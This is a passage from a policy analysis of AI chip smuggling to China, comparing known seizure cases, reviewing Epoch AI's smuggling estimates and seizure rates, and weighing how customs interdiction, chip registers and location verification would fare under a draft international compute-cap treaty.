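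A closer parallel is that Libya could not make the parts itself, just as Chinese companies cannot yet match Nvidia's best chips, which is why there is a black market for those chips. Nearly all of Libya's nuclear equipment came from abroad, and in January 2004 inspectors found the centrifuge components in unopened boxes. Libya had bought machine tools from Spain and Italy for its own workshop but had made little progress. Chinese companies, however, can fall back on weaker Chinese chips or rent computing power abroad, and for a few months in 2026 some could buy H200s legally. They also have engineers who know how to use a smuggled server as soon as it arrives.

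Because Libya's progress was slow, the authorities could still recover the parts they had missed. After Gaddafi agreed to disarm, the United States removed the centrifuges and components between January and March 2004, followed by the container that had arrived late. Authorities will not be able to recover servers running in a Chinese data centre unless China agrees to give them up.

The two buyers were also in different political positions. Libya wanted relief from its isolation, and because it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parts were evidence that it was breaking a promise. China has made no promise to avoid Nvidia's chips, so if the United States showed Chinese officials seized servers, they could reply that the only law broken was American.

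Smuggled chips are easier to identify than centrifuge parts. An officer who opens a crate of chips can read the model and serial numbers, whereas Malaysia's nuclear experts could not identify a centrifuge casing from a photograph. The difficult part is still knowing which crate to open. Informants can help with that for both kinds of cargo, as the man inside Benlin Yuan's company did in Operation Gatekeeper.

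## What the cases have in common, and how much of the traffic was stopped

Informants told the authorities which containers to unload from the BBC China and which New Jersey warehouse to visit in Operation Gatekeeper. In most of the other cases it is less clear what led officers to the goods, and in the two largest, officers never reached the shipments.

| Case | What first exposed it | Where officers stopped goods | Law they used | Taken | Got through |
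|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Informants in New Jersey, unclear in Atlanta | Atlanta and New Jersey | US export law | about $37 million of hardware | at least $50 million |
| ALX Solutions | Unclear, perhaps a mislabelled pallet | Perhaps Long Beach | US export law | at most one shipment | at least 20 shipments |
| Tampa | Unclear | On the way out of the United States | US export law | 50 H200s | 400 A100s |
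| Super Micro (New York) | Unclear, though the seller's own staff flagged the buyer | Nowhere | US export law | none announced | $510 million to $2.5 billion |
| Singapore | Unclear | Nowhere | Singapore fraud law | none announced | about $390 million, last traced to Malaysia |
| Kuala Lumpur | Warehouse checks, reason unknown | Airport free trade zone | Malaysian permit rule | 102 servers, about $25 million | unknown |
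| Taiwan | A customs query or a drug inquiry | Taiwan, before export | Permit rule for the stop, forgery and breach of trust for the charges | 56 servers | 74 servers |
| BBC China | CIA sources in the network | Taranto, Italy | Italian law, with the shipowner's consent | 5 containers | three earlier shipments and one late container |

### Tips and random checks

Officers stopped about 3,100 chips in the seven chip cases, assuming each board or server held eight. Half of those were in the two New Jersey stops, where agents had information from people close to the trade. No official has described any of the other stops as a random check. The stop in Taiwan comes closest, because customs officers there reportedly noticed irregularities in the last shipment, but a drug investigation may have led them to it. The agents in Atlanta came from BIS, whose job is to investigate, so they probably had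 a lead too.

The share that came from tips is probably at least half, since an agency protecting an informant has a reason to call the result a routine check. American investigators also seem to pick out shipments in advance. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. authorities allegedly placed secret tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, which draws on Reuters, reports that the investigators hid trackers in shipments they thought might be diverted to China. A tracker is most useful while the goods keep moving, so this tactic raises the detection rate more than the interception rate.

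The cases don't show how much work each method takes. One tip led agents to 14 pallets on the day they received it. Malaysian and Taiwanese customs have not disclosed how many crates they opened before finding any servers.

In every case where investigators could reconstruct a group's earlier shipments, the group had made at least one delivery before officers stopped any. Hsu's first 480 chips reached Hong Kong, and Flying Tiger's partners completed four deliveries before losing the fifth.

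The biggest schemes also lost the least in transit. This is partly a selection effect, because a small scheme may become public only when officers find its goods, while a $2.5 billion scheme leaves traces in sales records even if no one inspects its shipments. Large schemes are also harder to stop at an airport because their paperwork tends to look lawful.

Most of the officers who stopped chips could use a licence or permit rule that applied to the goods themselves, but Singapore's police could act only on a false promise made to a seller.

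### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Most smuggling presumably never becomes a case, so the total can only be estimated. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It estimated the total twice, reasoning that every smuggled chip must leave the lawful supply chain somewhere and then be sold to a buyer in China.

The diversion estimate starts from twelve allegations in indictments and news reports about 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. The two largest, involving Super Micro's alleged buyer (141,000 H100e) and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (111,000 H100e), make up about nine tenths of the total.

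Epoch AI then discounts the list, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may not have reached China. Finally it scales the result up for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

smuggled chips = (alleged chips × share that really reached China) ÷ detection rate

The resale estimate starts with dealers in China. Selling these chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and allows for larger volumes between April and July 2025, when the H20 was also banned. It assumes about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scales up the total to account for the rest.

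Nearly all of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a simulation that repeatedly draws each input at random from its plausible range and calculates the result. The median is about 530,000 H100e on the diversion side and 700,000 on the resale side. Averaging the two sets of draws, with more weight on diversion, gives a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

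The blend lies closer to the resale figure when diversion has more weight because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging spreads the effect of those values over more of the results. For example, averaging a draw of 400,000 equally with one of 2 million gives 1.2 million, well above either median.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, which is justified only if they tend to be wrong for different reasons. But they share some evidence, since five of the twelve cases are on both lists. Some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China may also be the ones in the New York indictment. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

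### What the detection rate does to the answer

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is about 25 percent, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote puts the upper end at 60). A quarter of 530,000 is about 130,000, so the known cases contribute roughly that much after the discounts. Medians do not multiply exactly, but the figure is good enough to show how the diversion estimate changes.

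| Assumed detection rate | Diversion estimate |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1.3 million H100e |
| 25% | about 530,000 |
| 50% | about 265,000 |
| 80% | about 165,000 |

Nobody has measured what share of smuggled AI chips is detected. For its estimate, Epoch AI drew on detection rates of about 25 percent for tax evasion and about 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender can expose all of that person's earlier sales, as happened with ALX.

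The true rate may be lower, because a tax office knows who its taxpayers are, while a front company may exist for only a few months under a name no investigator has heard. But the rate should be measured as a share of chips, not schemes, and very large schemes are hard to hide. Company-1's growth alone triggered an audit. If the authorities have found most of the largest schemes, they may know about well over a quarter of the chips even if they have missed most of the smugglers.

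The resale estimate provides a partial check on the 25 percent detection rate because it does not use that rate. If its median of 700,000 is right, the known cases are about 19 percent of the total. That is close to 25 percent, but the resale range is wide enough to also fit a rate of 10 or 50 percent.

### Earlier estimates, and Nvidia's objections

In late 2023, CNAS thought smuggling was still fairly limited but expected it to grow. In June 2025, it estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers had also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers thought the sellers' figures were likely unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later built on the CNAS figure to estimate a total of 452,000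 H100e for 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to CNAS's figure. This agreement is only limited confirmation, because Zakaria started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI based the resale part of its model on CNAS's work. The $3.2 billion gap in Malaysia's trade data is more independent evidence, but it covers only one route and may include lawful trade.

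In public, Nvidia has mostly questioned whether smuggling on this scale is plausible. When the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion worth of its chips had entered China illegally, the company replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because data centres need service and support (Newsio, *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’*, 2025). This is a reasonable argument about companies that want to run tens of thousands of chips as one cluster. But Digitimes reported that Chinese buyers were paying $420,000 to $490,000 for a rack of eight B200s, about 50 percent above the standard price, and they probably would not keep paying that for machines they could not run.

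An Nvidia spokesperson also mocked the AI company Anthropic's account of chips hidden in fake baby bumps and shipped with live lobsters, calling these stories "tall tales", Fortune reported. Nvidia is surely right that such methods could not move hundreds of thousands of chips, but the goods in the large cases went as ordinary freight.

Nvidia's denial of more elaborate fraud has held up less well. Gizmodo quotes the company calling it "far-fetched" that smugglers would deceive it with fake data centres, then dismantle them and send the parts to China. Prosecutors in New York and Keelung allege something fairly similar, with dummy servers in one case and a sham lease in the other. Nvidia also denies that smugglers have found a route through Latin America. Its head for the region said the company screens out suspicious bulk orders from unfamiliar countries, according to Patrick in *Nvidia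 denies Latin America role in chip smuggling*. That may well stop clumsy buyers, but in the Taiwanese case the man who allegedly vouched for the buyer was a manager at Nvidia.

Jensen Huang, when he was chief executive, went further and said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the remark in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) and contrasted it with the charges over Hao Global and Super Micro. The claim can no longer be defended, because Hsu and Sun have both pleaded guilty.

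### What C4ADS found in public records

In September 2026, C4ADS published the results of a search of public records for signs of chip smuggling. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These shipments averaged $268,000 each, less than the black-market price of one eight-chip H100 server, so this trade looks separate from, and smaller than, the one in the New York indictment.

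Some of the university purchases may not have involved smuggling. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists a state telecommunications institute that bought four A100s, and a maritime university in Shanghai that invited bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. Nvidia could sell A100s to China until October 2022 and A800s until October 2023, when the US government applied new limits ahead of schedule, so a dealer might have been selling old stock. The contracts are better evidence of how buyers obtain restricted chips than of smuggling. The chips are often part of large, mixed orders from regional dealers with no established licence to sell Nvidia's goods.

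C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name, and it considers its totals almost certainly too low. These totals do not help much in choosing between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

### The disputed chips at Megaspeed

C4ADS also traced the ownership of Megaspeed and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. The total number of smuggled chips depends heavily on whether the company's chips went there. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia's inspectors catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The inspectors did not catalogue the remaining 50,000 or so, most of which were Blackwells.

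Nvidia disputes that any chips went missing. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Nvidia's account and Bloomberg's findings. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December, it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but did not give a number. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment.

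The two sides also disagree about when Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips ended. Nvidia says it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November. Megaspeed may have ordered them before the ban or bought them from another seller. The import is also not evidence that the chips went on to China.

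Other evidence is just as ambiguous. The Office of Senator Cotton cited a report that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The chips could have been stored there until the power was connected or until they could be shipped elsewhere.

The investigation, which began in 2024 according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), is now criminal. In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, after which the Justice Department took the lead. The statement announced no charges and was partly a defence of the Commerce Department, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The same story reports that Jensen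 Huang resigned from Nvidia after disclosing an affair, reportedly with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Outsiders will therefore want evidence about the inventory from sources other than Nvidia.

Epoch AI handles the dispute by using a range of zero to 50,000 for the number of Megaspeed chips that reached China. At the midpoints of the Megaspeed and Super Micro ranges, Megaspeed accounts for about 30 percent of the discounted cases. The diversion estimate should fall from 530,000 H100e to about 375,000 if investigators clear the company completely, and rise to about 685,000 if all 50,000 chips went to China.

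### The share that officers seized

The seized share can be estimated through the end of 2025, the period Epoch AI's total covers. Operation Gatekeeper accounts for nearly all the hardware that officers are publicly known to have stopped by then.

1. Agents detained about $37 million worth of hardware.
2. Epoch AI values the Super Micro servers at $2.5 billion and their computing power at 141,000 H100e, or about $17,700 per H100e.
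3. At that price, the detained hardware comes to about 2,100 H100e.
4. Adding those to the 660,000 that got through makes 662,100, of which officers stopped about 0.3 percent.

The share is 0.7 percent using Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 and 0.13 percent using its high estimate of 1.6 million. Even if the Justice Department's figure of $50 million, which included cash, had all been chips, the share would rise to just under 1 percent on the low estimate.

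The values do not match exactly. Hsu paid about $22,500 per H100 on a bare board, while the Super Micro price covers complete servers with a large share of newer chips, which give more computing power per dollar. At Hsu's price, the detained goods come to 1,640 H100e, or 0.25 percent. Counting the individual chips gives nearly the same result.

If the 2026 seizures are included, the seizures and the smuggling estimate also cover different periods. At the same price, Malaysia's $25 million comes to about 1,400 H100e, though customs included duties and taxes in that valuation. Taiwan's 56 servers come to 1,120 H100e, which would bring the total to about 4,600. If smuggling continued through November 2026 at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 pace of 480,000 H100e a year, the share seized would be about 0.4 percent. On the implausible assumption that smuggling stopped altogether on 1 January 2026, it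 would be 0.7 percent.

Some seizures may be secret, but to raise the rate to 10 percent by the end of 2025, officers would have had to stop about 73,000 H100e, worth $1.3 billion. That is 35 times what they are known to have stopped, and agencies generally like to announce large seizures.

Pooling the Gatekeeper, Taiwanese, New York and Singapore cases gives an interception rate between 2 and 5 percent, depending on how much of Company-1's $2.5 billion in servers reached China. This range uses no estimate of undetected smuggling, so the result does not depend entirely on such guesses. It does count the Singapore servers as delivered, although their final destination is unknown. The rates in the Gatekeeper and Taiwanese cases were 42 and 43 percent, but both cases became public with goods already in custody.

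These percentages exclude sales that the authorities prevented, such as Hsu's unfilled orders or anything Company-1 would have bought after August 2025.

### Would more officers seize more?

BIS's enforcement unit has $122 million and 299 positions for the 2026 fiscal year, including 25 officials stationed abroad. In his testimony *FY27 BIS Budget*, agency head Kessler (2026) called his staff overburdened and asked Congress to raise those figures to $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. The request for BIS as a whole is $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

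BIS has already expanded its presence abroad from the 12 export control officers it had in June 2025, when Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported a plan for 30. Its enforcement budget is also more than double the $55 million that CNAS cited. The agency's total budget rose by only $44 million over the same period, so some of the enforcement increase must reflect a different way of counting or money moved from elsewhere in BIS.

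These agents enforce controls on everything from firearms to chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average load at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent.

Customs capacity is harder to judge because BIS's figures do not cover US Customs and Border Protection or any foreign customs service, and the seizure announcements do not include the number of crates officers opened without finding anything. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, enough to fill 35,000 servers. The seven known stops averaged about 55 servers each. At that size, the year's traffic would have been roughly 640 consignments. If officers somewhere along the route had opened 1 percent of them and recognised the contents, they would have found about six. Only three or four stops are known from 2025, and at least two of them followed tips,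 so checks made without a tip probably caught well under 1 percent.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit for Congress, provides the best evidence on staffing. Funded enforcement positions at BIS grew by 44 percent between 2013 and 2024, from 171 to 247. Between 2013 and 2023, end-use checks rose by 46 percent, from 1,033 to 1,509. The combined number of criminal charges, administrative charges, and actions that prevented or deterred a violation rose by 32 percent, from 1,403 to 1,846.

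Activity grew roughly in line with staff, which is weak evidence that more officers produce more seizures. A warning letter and a seized shipment count equally in the combined total, and GAO compared only two years. The rules also expanded greatly between those years, so even an unchanged staff would have had more violations to find. When GAO asked for the analysis behind BIS's staffing requests, BIS did not supply the model it had used.

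Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kessler's figures show penalties rising from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but the largest recent ones he listed were against Applied Materials, over chipmaking equipment, and Cadence, over design software. Both are established companies that could pay, whereas Hao Global, which prosecutors described as having almost no assets, could not have paid a fine on that scale.

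If seizures rose in proportion to the positions Kessler requested, the share of traffic stopped would go from about 0.3 percent to 0.7 percent. The share would rise much further only if each new officer found far more than current officers do. That is possible because agents already have leads they lack the time to follow. In the Gatekeeper case, false declarations sat in the government's export database for two months before an informant gave agents a reason to search for them.

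## What seizures could do under a limit on computing power

By the end of 2025, officers had stopped roughly 0.3 percent of the AI chips smuggled to China, based on the median estimate of how many were smuggled. They acted under one country's export controls, which most states along the route had no duty to enforce. Some researchers want a compute cap, an agreement between states to limit the computing power that anyone may hold or use to train AI. A cap would give customs services more authority than they have now, but they would also need to stop a far larger share of smuggled chips. Under export controls, each seized server makes AI development in China slightly slower or more expensive, so stopping only some shipments is still useful. Under a low cap, a handful of smuggled servers could be enough to exceed the limit.

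### A draft treaty with a limit of 16 H100s

An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), called for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cover the chips in much more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, and believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist today.

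The draft limits both training and hardware. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums a chip performs. That is about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 H100s would have to keep it at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Two eight-chip H100 servers would reach that limit exactly, and a third would exceed it. A single server with eight B300s would also exceed it, because each B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, making the server equivalent to 20 H100s.

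Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the chips work on 8-bit numbers at half their top speed. They also doubt that governments could enforce a much lower limit. They think a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to find, but one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Several of the draft's provisions would matter to a customs officer:

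- Within 120 days, each member gives a new international body a register of its chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and then updates it at least every 90 days.
- Members give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within one country, and wait for the body's approval. For international shipments, both governments agree the route, custody and receipt with the body.
- Monitors track every new chip from the factory until someone installs it at a declared site.
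- Sales between members normally go ahead, and sales to outsiders normally do not.

The draft lists "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters" among its "Protective Actions", last-resort measures that also include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. A state would need credible evidence of a violation and, except in an emergency, would first have to try measures such as sanctions. The other members promise not to retaliate. Because a "cluster" includes any set of chips above the limit, three H100 servers in a crate would count even if they weren't plugged in.

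If governments cannot monitor production and prevent smuggling, Scher and colleagues' fallback is to stop making AI chips altogether. Permitted uses would then lose the benefits of new chips, but officers would no longer have to tell lawful new chips from diverted ones.

### What would change at the airport

The largest change would be China's membership in the draft treaty. Smugglers today are safe once their goods reach Shenzhen, but under the treaty Chinese customs officers would have to enforce the cap. Most of today's smuggling would also become unnecessary, because an American company could normally sell chips to a declared data centre in Shenzhen. The remaining smugglers would supply undeclared sites or states outside the treaty. Some of their chips would never cross a border, so customs officers could not intercept them.

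Under a treaty, an officer in any member state who found AI chips in a transit warehouse would only need to check whether the international body had approved the shipment. Malaysia's 30-day notice rule already works in much the same way, but only for Malaysia. There would also be fewer lawful shipments of AI servers among which a smuggler could hide chips.

There would still be just as many crates of other electronics, so a cap would do more to clarify what officers are allowed to hold than to help them find it.

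Buyers would also have a stronger motive. If everyone else stopped at 10²⁴ FLOP, a government that secretly trained a model with ten times as much could gain a lead that no amount of spending would give it today. Unlike Flying Tiger, it could tell its own customs officers to let a shipment pass, or use military aircraft and diplomatic bags, which foreign officers normally may not search.

### What losses do to a trader, and to a government

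Suppose officers seize a share p of the chips a trader sends. To deliver N chips, he must send N/(1 − p). If he buys each chip at cost c and resells it at m times that cost, he takes in an average of (1 − p) × m × c per chip sent. He breaks even when that equals c, which gives p = 1 − 1/m. At a resale price of 1.5 times cost, he can lose a third of his chips before he starts losing money, and at twice the cost he can lose half.

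| Share seized | Chips sent to deliver 100 | Resale price at which a trader breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | about 100 | 1.003 times cost |
| 10% | 111 | 1.11 times cost |
| 33% | 150 | 1.5 times cost |
| 43% | 175 | 1.75 times cost |
| 50% | 200 | 2 times cost |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10 times cost |

The 43 percent that Taiwanese customs stopped in the Keelung case is close to the break-even point. Prosecutors' figures imply that the group made between 60 and 90 percent on each server it delivered, depending on what the servers really cost. It could therefore afford to lose between 38 and 48 percent. In money, it gained $21.2 million on the 74 delivered servers, while the 56 stopped ones had cost somewhere between $18 million and $27 million. If Taiwan keeps those servers, the scheme as a whole may have made a small profit or a small loss. (Part of any loss may fall on Albatron, the distributor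 that advanced the money.)

A seizure rate like Taiwan's would probably drive many traders out of business at current prices, if officers could sustain it against all of them. Chinese buyers have reportedly paid about 50 percent above the standard price for B200 servers, and that premium would not cover a 43 percent loss. But traders could raise their prices, and at the estimated seizure rate of 0.3 percent they hardly need to. The formula also leaves out the risk of arrest.

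A government buying chips for its own use does not have to resell them, so it has no break-even point. It only has to decide whether N servers are worth N/(1 − p) times the price of one, where p is the share seized. For 15 H100 servers at $400,000 each, that is $6 million with no losses and $60 million if officers seize nine out of ten, which is less than many governments pay for a single fighter aircraft.

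### How many servers a violator would need

The number of servers needed to break a cap depends on how high the cap is and how long the violator will wait. Under the draft treaty's assumptions, one H100 performs about 8.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Reaching 10²⁴ operations in that time takes about 117 H100s, or 15 servers. The servers would weigh about 2.5 tonnes in their packaging and draw 150 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply. The 74 servers delivered in the Keelung case could perform 10²⁴ operations in eight days.

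The table compares this limit with two higher ones, which are illustrations and not part of the proposal. If smugglers send S H100-equivalents and a violator needs R of them, officers must seize a share greater than 1 − R/S to leave him short. The first seizure rate assumes that he can draw on all the chips smuggled in a year at the estimated 2025 pace, or 480,000 H100-equivalents. The second assumes that he can draw on a tenth of them.

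| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Servers | Rate needed if he draws on all 480,000 | Rate needed if he draws on 48,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 117 | 15 | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 11,700 | about 1,460 | 98% | 76% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 117,000 | about 14,600 | 76% | none, as he has too few chips |

No customs service has come near the seizure rates in the top row. A cap would presumably reduce smuggling, but even if smugglers sent only 1,000 H100-equivalents a year, officers would have to seize 88 percent of them. CNAS (2023) suggested that smuggling into China should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, which is about the right order of magnitude for this limit, but it expected thousands to tens of thousands. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000.

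The task in the top row may also get harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 117 H100s today would take 39 next year and 13 the year after, which is below the 16-chip limit. Their treaty therefore also restricts AI research, which customs seizures cannot enforce.

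Seizures can also reveal that someone is violating a cap. Known stops of AI chips have averaged about 55 servers each. At that size, a violator would need one consignment to break the 10²⁴ limit, 27 to break 10²⁶ and 266 to break 10²⁷. If officers have only a 1 percent chance of stopping each consignment, their chance of stopping at least one is 1 percent for the 10²⁴ limit, 24 percent for 10²⁶ and 93 percent for 10²⁷. Even poor customs work would therefore probably expose a violator who relied on smuggling to break a high limit. Satellite images could also expose such a violator, because the 117,000 H100s needed to break the 10²⁷ limit use about 146 megawatts, and the power lines and cooling equipment are visible in those images.

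Under a low limit, seizures work as an alarm only if officers already catch most shipments. Suppose they stop 90 percent. A government that spent about $132 million on 22 separate consignments of 15 servers would have a 90 percent chance of getting at least one through. On average, it would lose about 20 consignments, and the first would have a 10 percent chance of arriving. The government could afford the lost servers, but it could hardly expect to keep the project secret.

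Other governments would still have to work out who the buyer was. The seizures in Kuala Lumpur have not led to any public statement about where the servers were going, and a state could use the same kind of front company to hide its role. The draft treaty allows inspections of suspected sites on 24 hours' notice, but only if the executive council agrees by consensus. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could then cite the seized servers as evidence for a Protective Action, which does not need the council's prior approval but is much more dangerous than an inspection.

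### What officers could not seize

The most obvious gap is that seizures in transit would miss chips already in place. An estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, more than 5,000 times what a violator needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Lawful buyers around the world have many more. Scher and colleagues propose looking for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, interviews, informants and sting operations. Inspectors would go to the largest data centres on the first day, partly to stop anyone from smuggling chips out.

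Their schedule for finding the rest roughly matches how fast each size of cluster could break the rule. Authorities would register clusters above 1,000 H100s by day 10, and a cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. They would register clusters above 100 by day 100, and a cluster of 100 would need about 117 days. The smallest clusters would be registered within two years. This schedule leaves little margin for delay. Hidden chips would eventually wear out, but AI chips typically last a few years, which is long enough for an owner who needs them for only 100 days.

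Seizures also can't reach domestic production, because a chip made and used in the same country never crosses a border. China has its own growing chip industry. The Chinese company Huawei also allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If so, that one scheme involved far more chips than all the known server cases together, and an officer looking for smuggled Nvidia servers could have missed them all. Such orders have to be checked at the factory before it accepts them. The draft treaty would put monitors where companies make the processors and the special memory they use. Very few companies make either, so this may be easier than watching airports.

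Renting computing power involves no shipment. A Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet and receive the results as a data file. The American rule of 19 November 2026 tries to address this by controlling the chips before they reach the data centre. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access in third countries to get around the controls on physical shipments.

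According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold of about 760 H100s covers all sites that are networked to work as one, and the rule still applies if an operator exports chips for a permitted purpose and later finds a Chinese customer. Operators that were already renting out more than the threshold to Chinese companies when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl, reports that the House of Representatives has voted 369 to 22 for a Remote Access Security Act on the same subject.

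The rule may help preserve America's lead, but it is far too loose for a low cap. On the draft treaty's assumptions, 760 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers, some of whom will have front companies. Scher and colleagues would instead have inspectors check what the chips are being used for. One of their suggestions is to connect chips with links that are fast enough for running a finished model but too slow for training a large one.

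### Registers, location checks and approved carriers

With an up-to-date register, an officer could check who owns a server now, as well as who first bought it, and whether it should be in the airport. CNAS (2025) argues that BIS already has the powers to require the notices that would feed such a register, so the United States could start without waiting for a treaty. But the register would help only if servers carried their correct serial numbers, and smugglers can move the stickers, as the defendants in New York allegedly did.

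Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how to check a chip's location after delivery. A computer at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, light could have covered at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres. A chip that answers a computer in Kuala Lumpur that quickly cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. By delaying the reply, an owner can make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. GPS would be less useful because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls.

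The proof of identity depends on a secret key stored in the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key and let another device answer in its place. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences instead, and in small tests they identified up to 100 percent of chips correctly. The weakness of stored keys matters more under a cap than under export controls, because a government evading the cap would be much better equipped than a dealer to extract them.

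A chip in a crate has no power, so it cannot respond to a location check. Location checks therefore reveal that a server is missing, probably after it has arrived elsewhere, and raise the detection rate more than the interception rate. The trackers that American investigators have hidden in some shipments are better for following goods in transit.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system for verifying chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 20 smuggled H100s. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The two are compatible if the software is cheap and most of the expense comes from inspecting sites where chips stop responding. CSET considers pings backed by inspections the best available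 method, because they would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it thinks people have paid too little attention to the shortcomings. It recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands, and having a certified third party run the system to avoid conflicts of interest.

Even a good system would produce many false alarms. Suppose a register covers a million chips, and 1 percent of them are silent at any moment because of repairs, storage or network faults. Those 10,000 silent chips are about 85 times the 117 that a violator needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Inspectors could probably notice that a large customer's chips had all gone silent together, but they would struggle to notice 117 chips missing from a hundred owners.

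Approved carriers would help most while the goods are moving. Harithas would add certified distributors to his plan for approved logistics firms, so that a government-vetted company would handle each step from sale to delivery. An AI server in any other carrier's hands would then be suspicious. Honest buyers could easily afford the service. If special handling added $2,000 to a $400,000 server, the price would rise by half a percent. But the approved firms would take on more paperwork and liability, and small forwarders would lose business to them. The plan would also do nothing about servers that are never declared as AI servers.

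### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS, it would require controlled chips to have security mechanisms before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In mid-November, lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip security bills to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

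The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on chips going to or moving within foreign countries, and lets it choose the kind, such as pings or periodic inspections. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several checks on locations, buyers and uses that governments could introduce in about the same time. The bill would not cover chips that stay in the United States, so it could supply the technology for a cap but not the full register that a cap needs.

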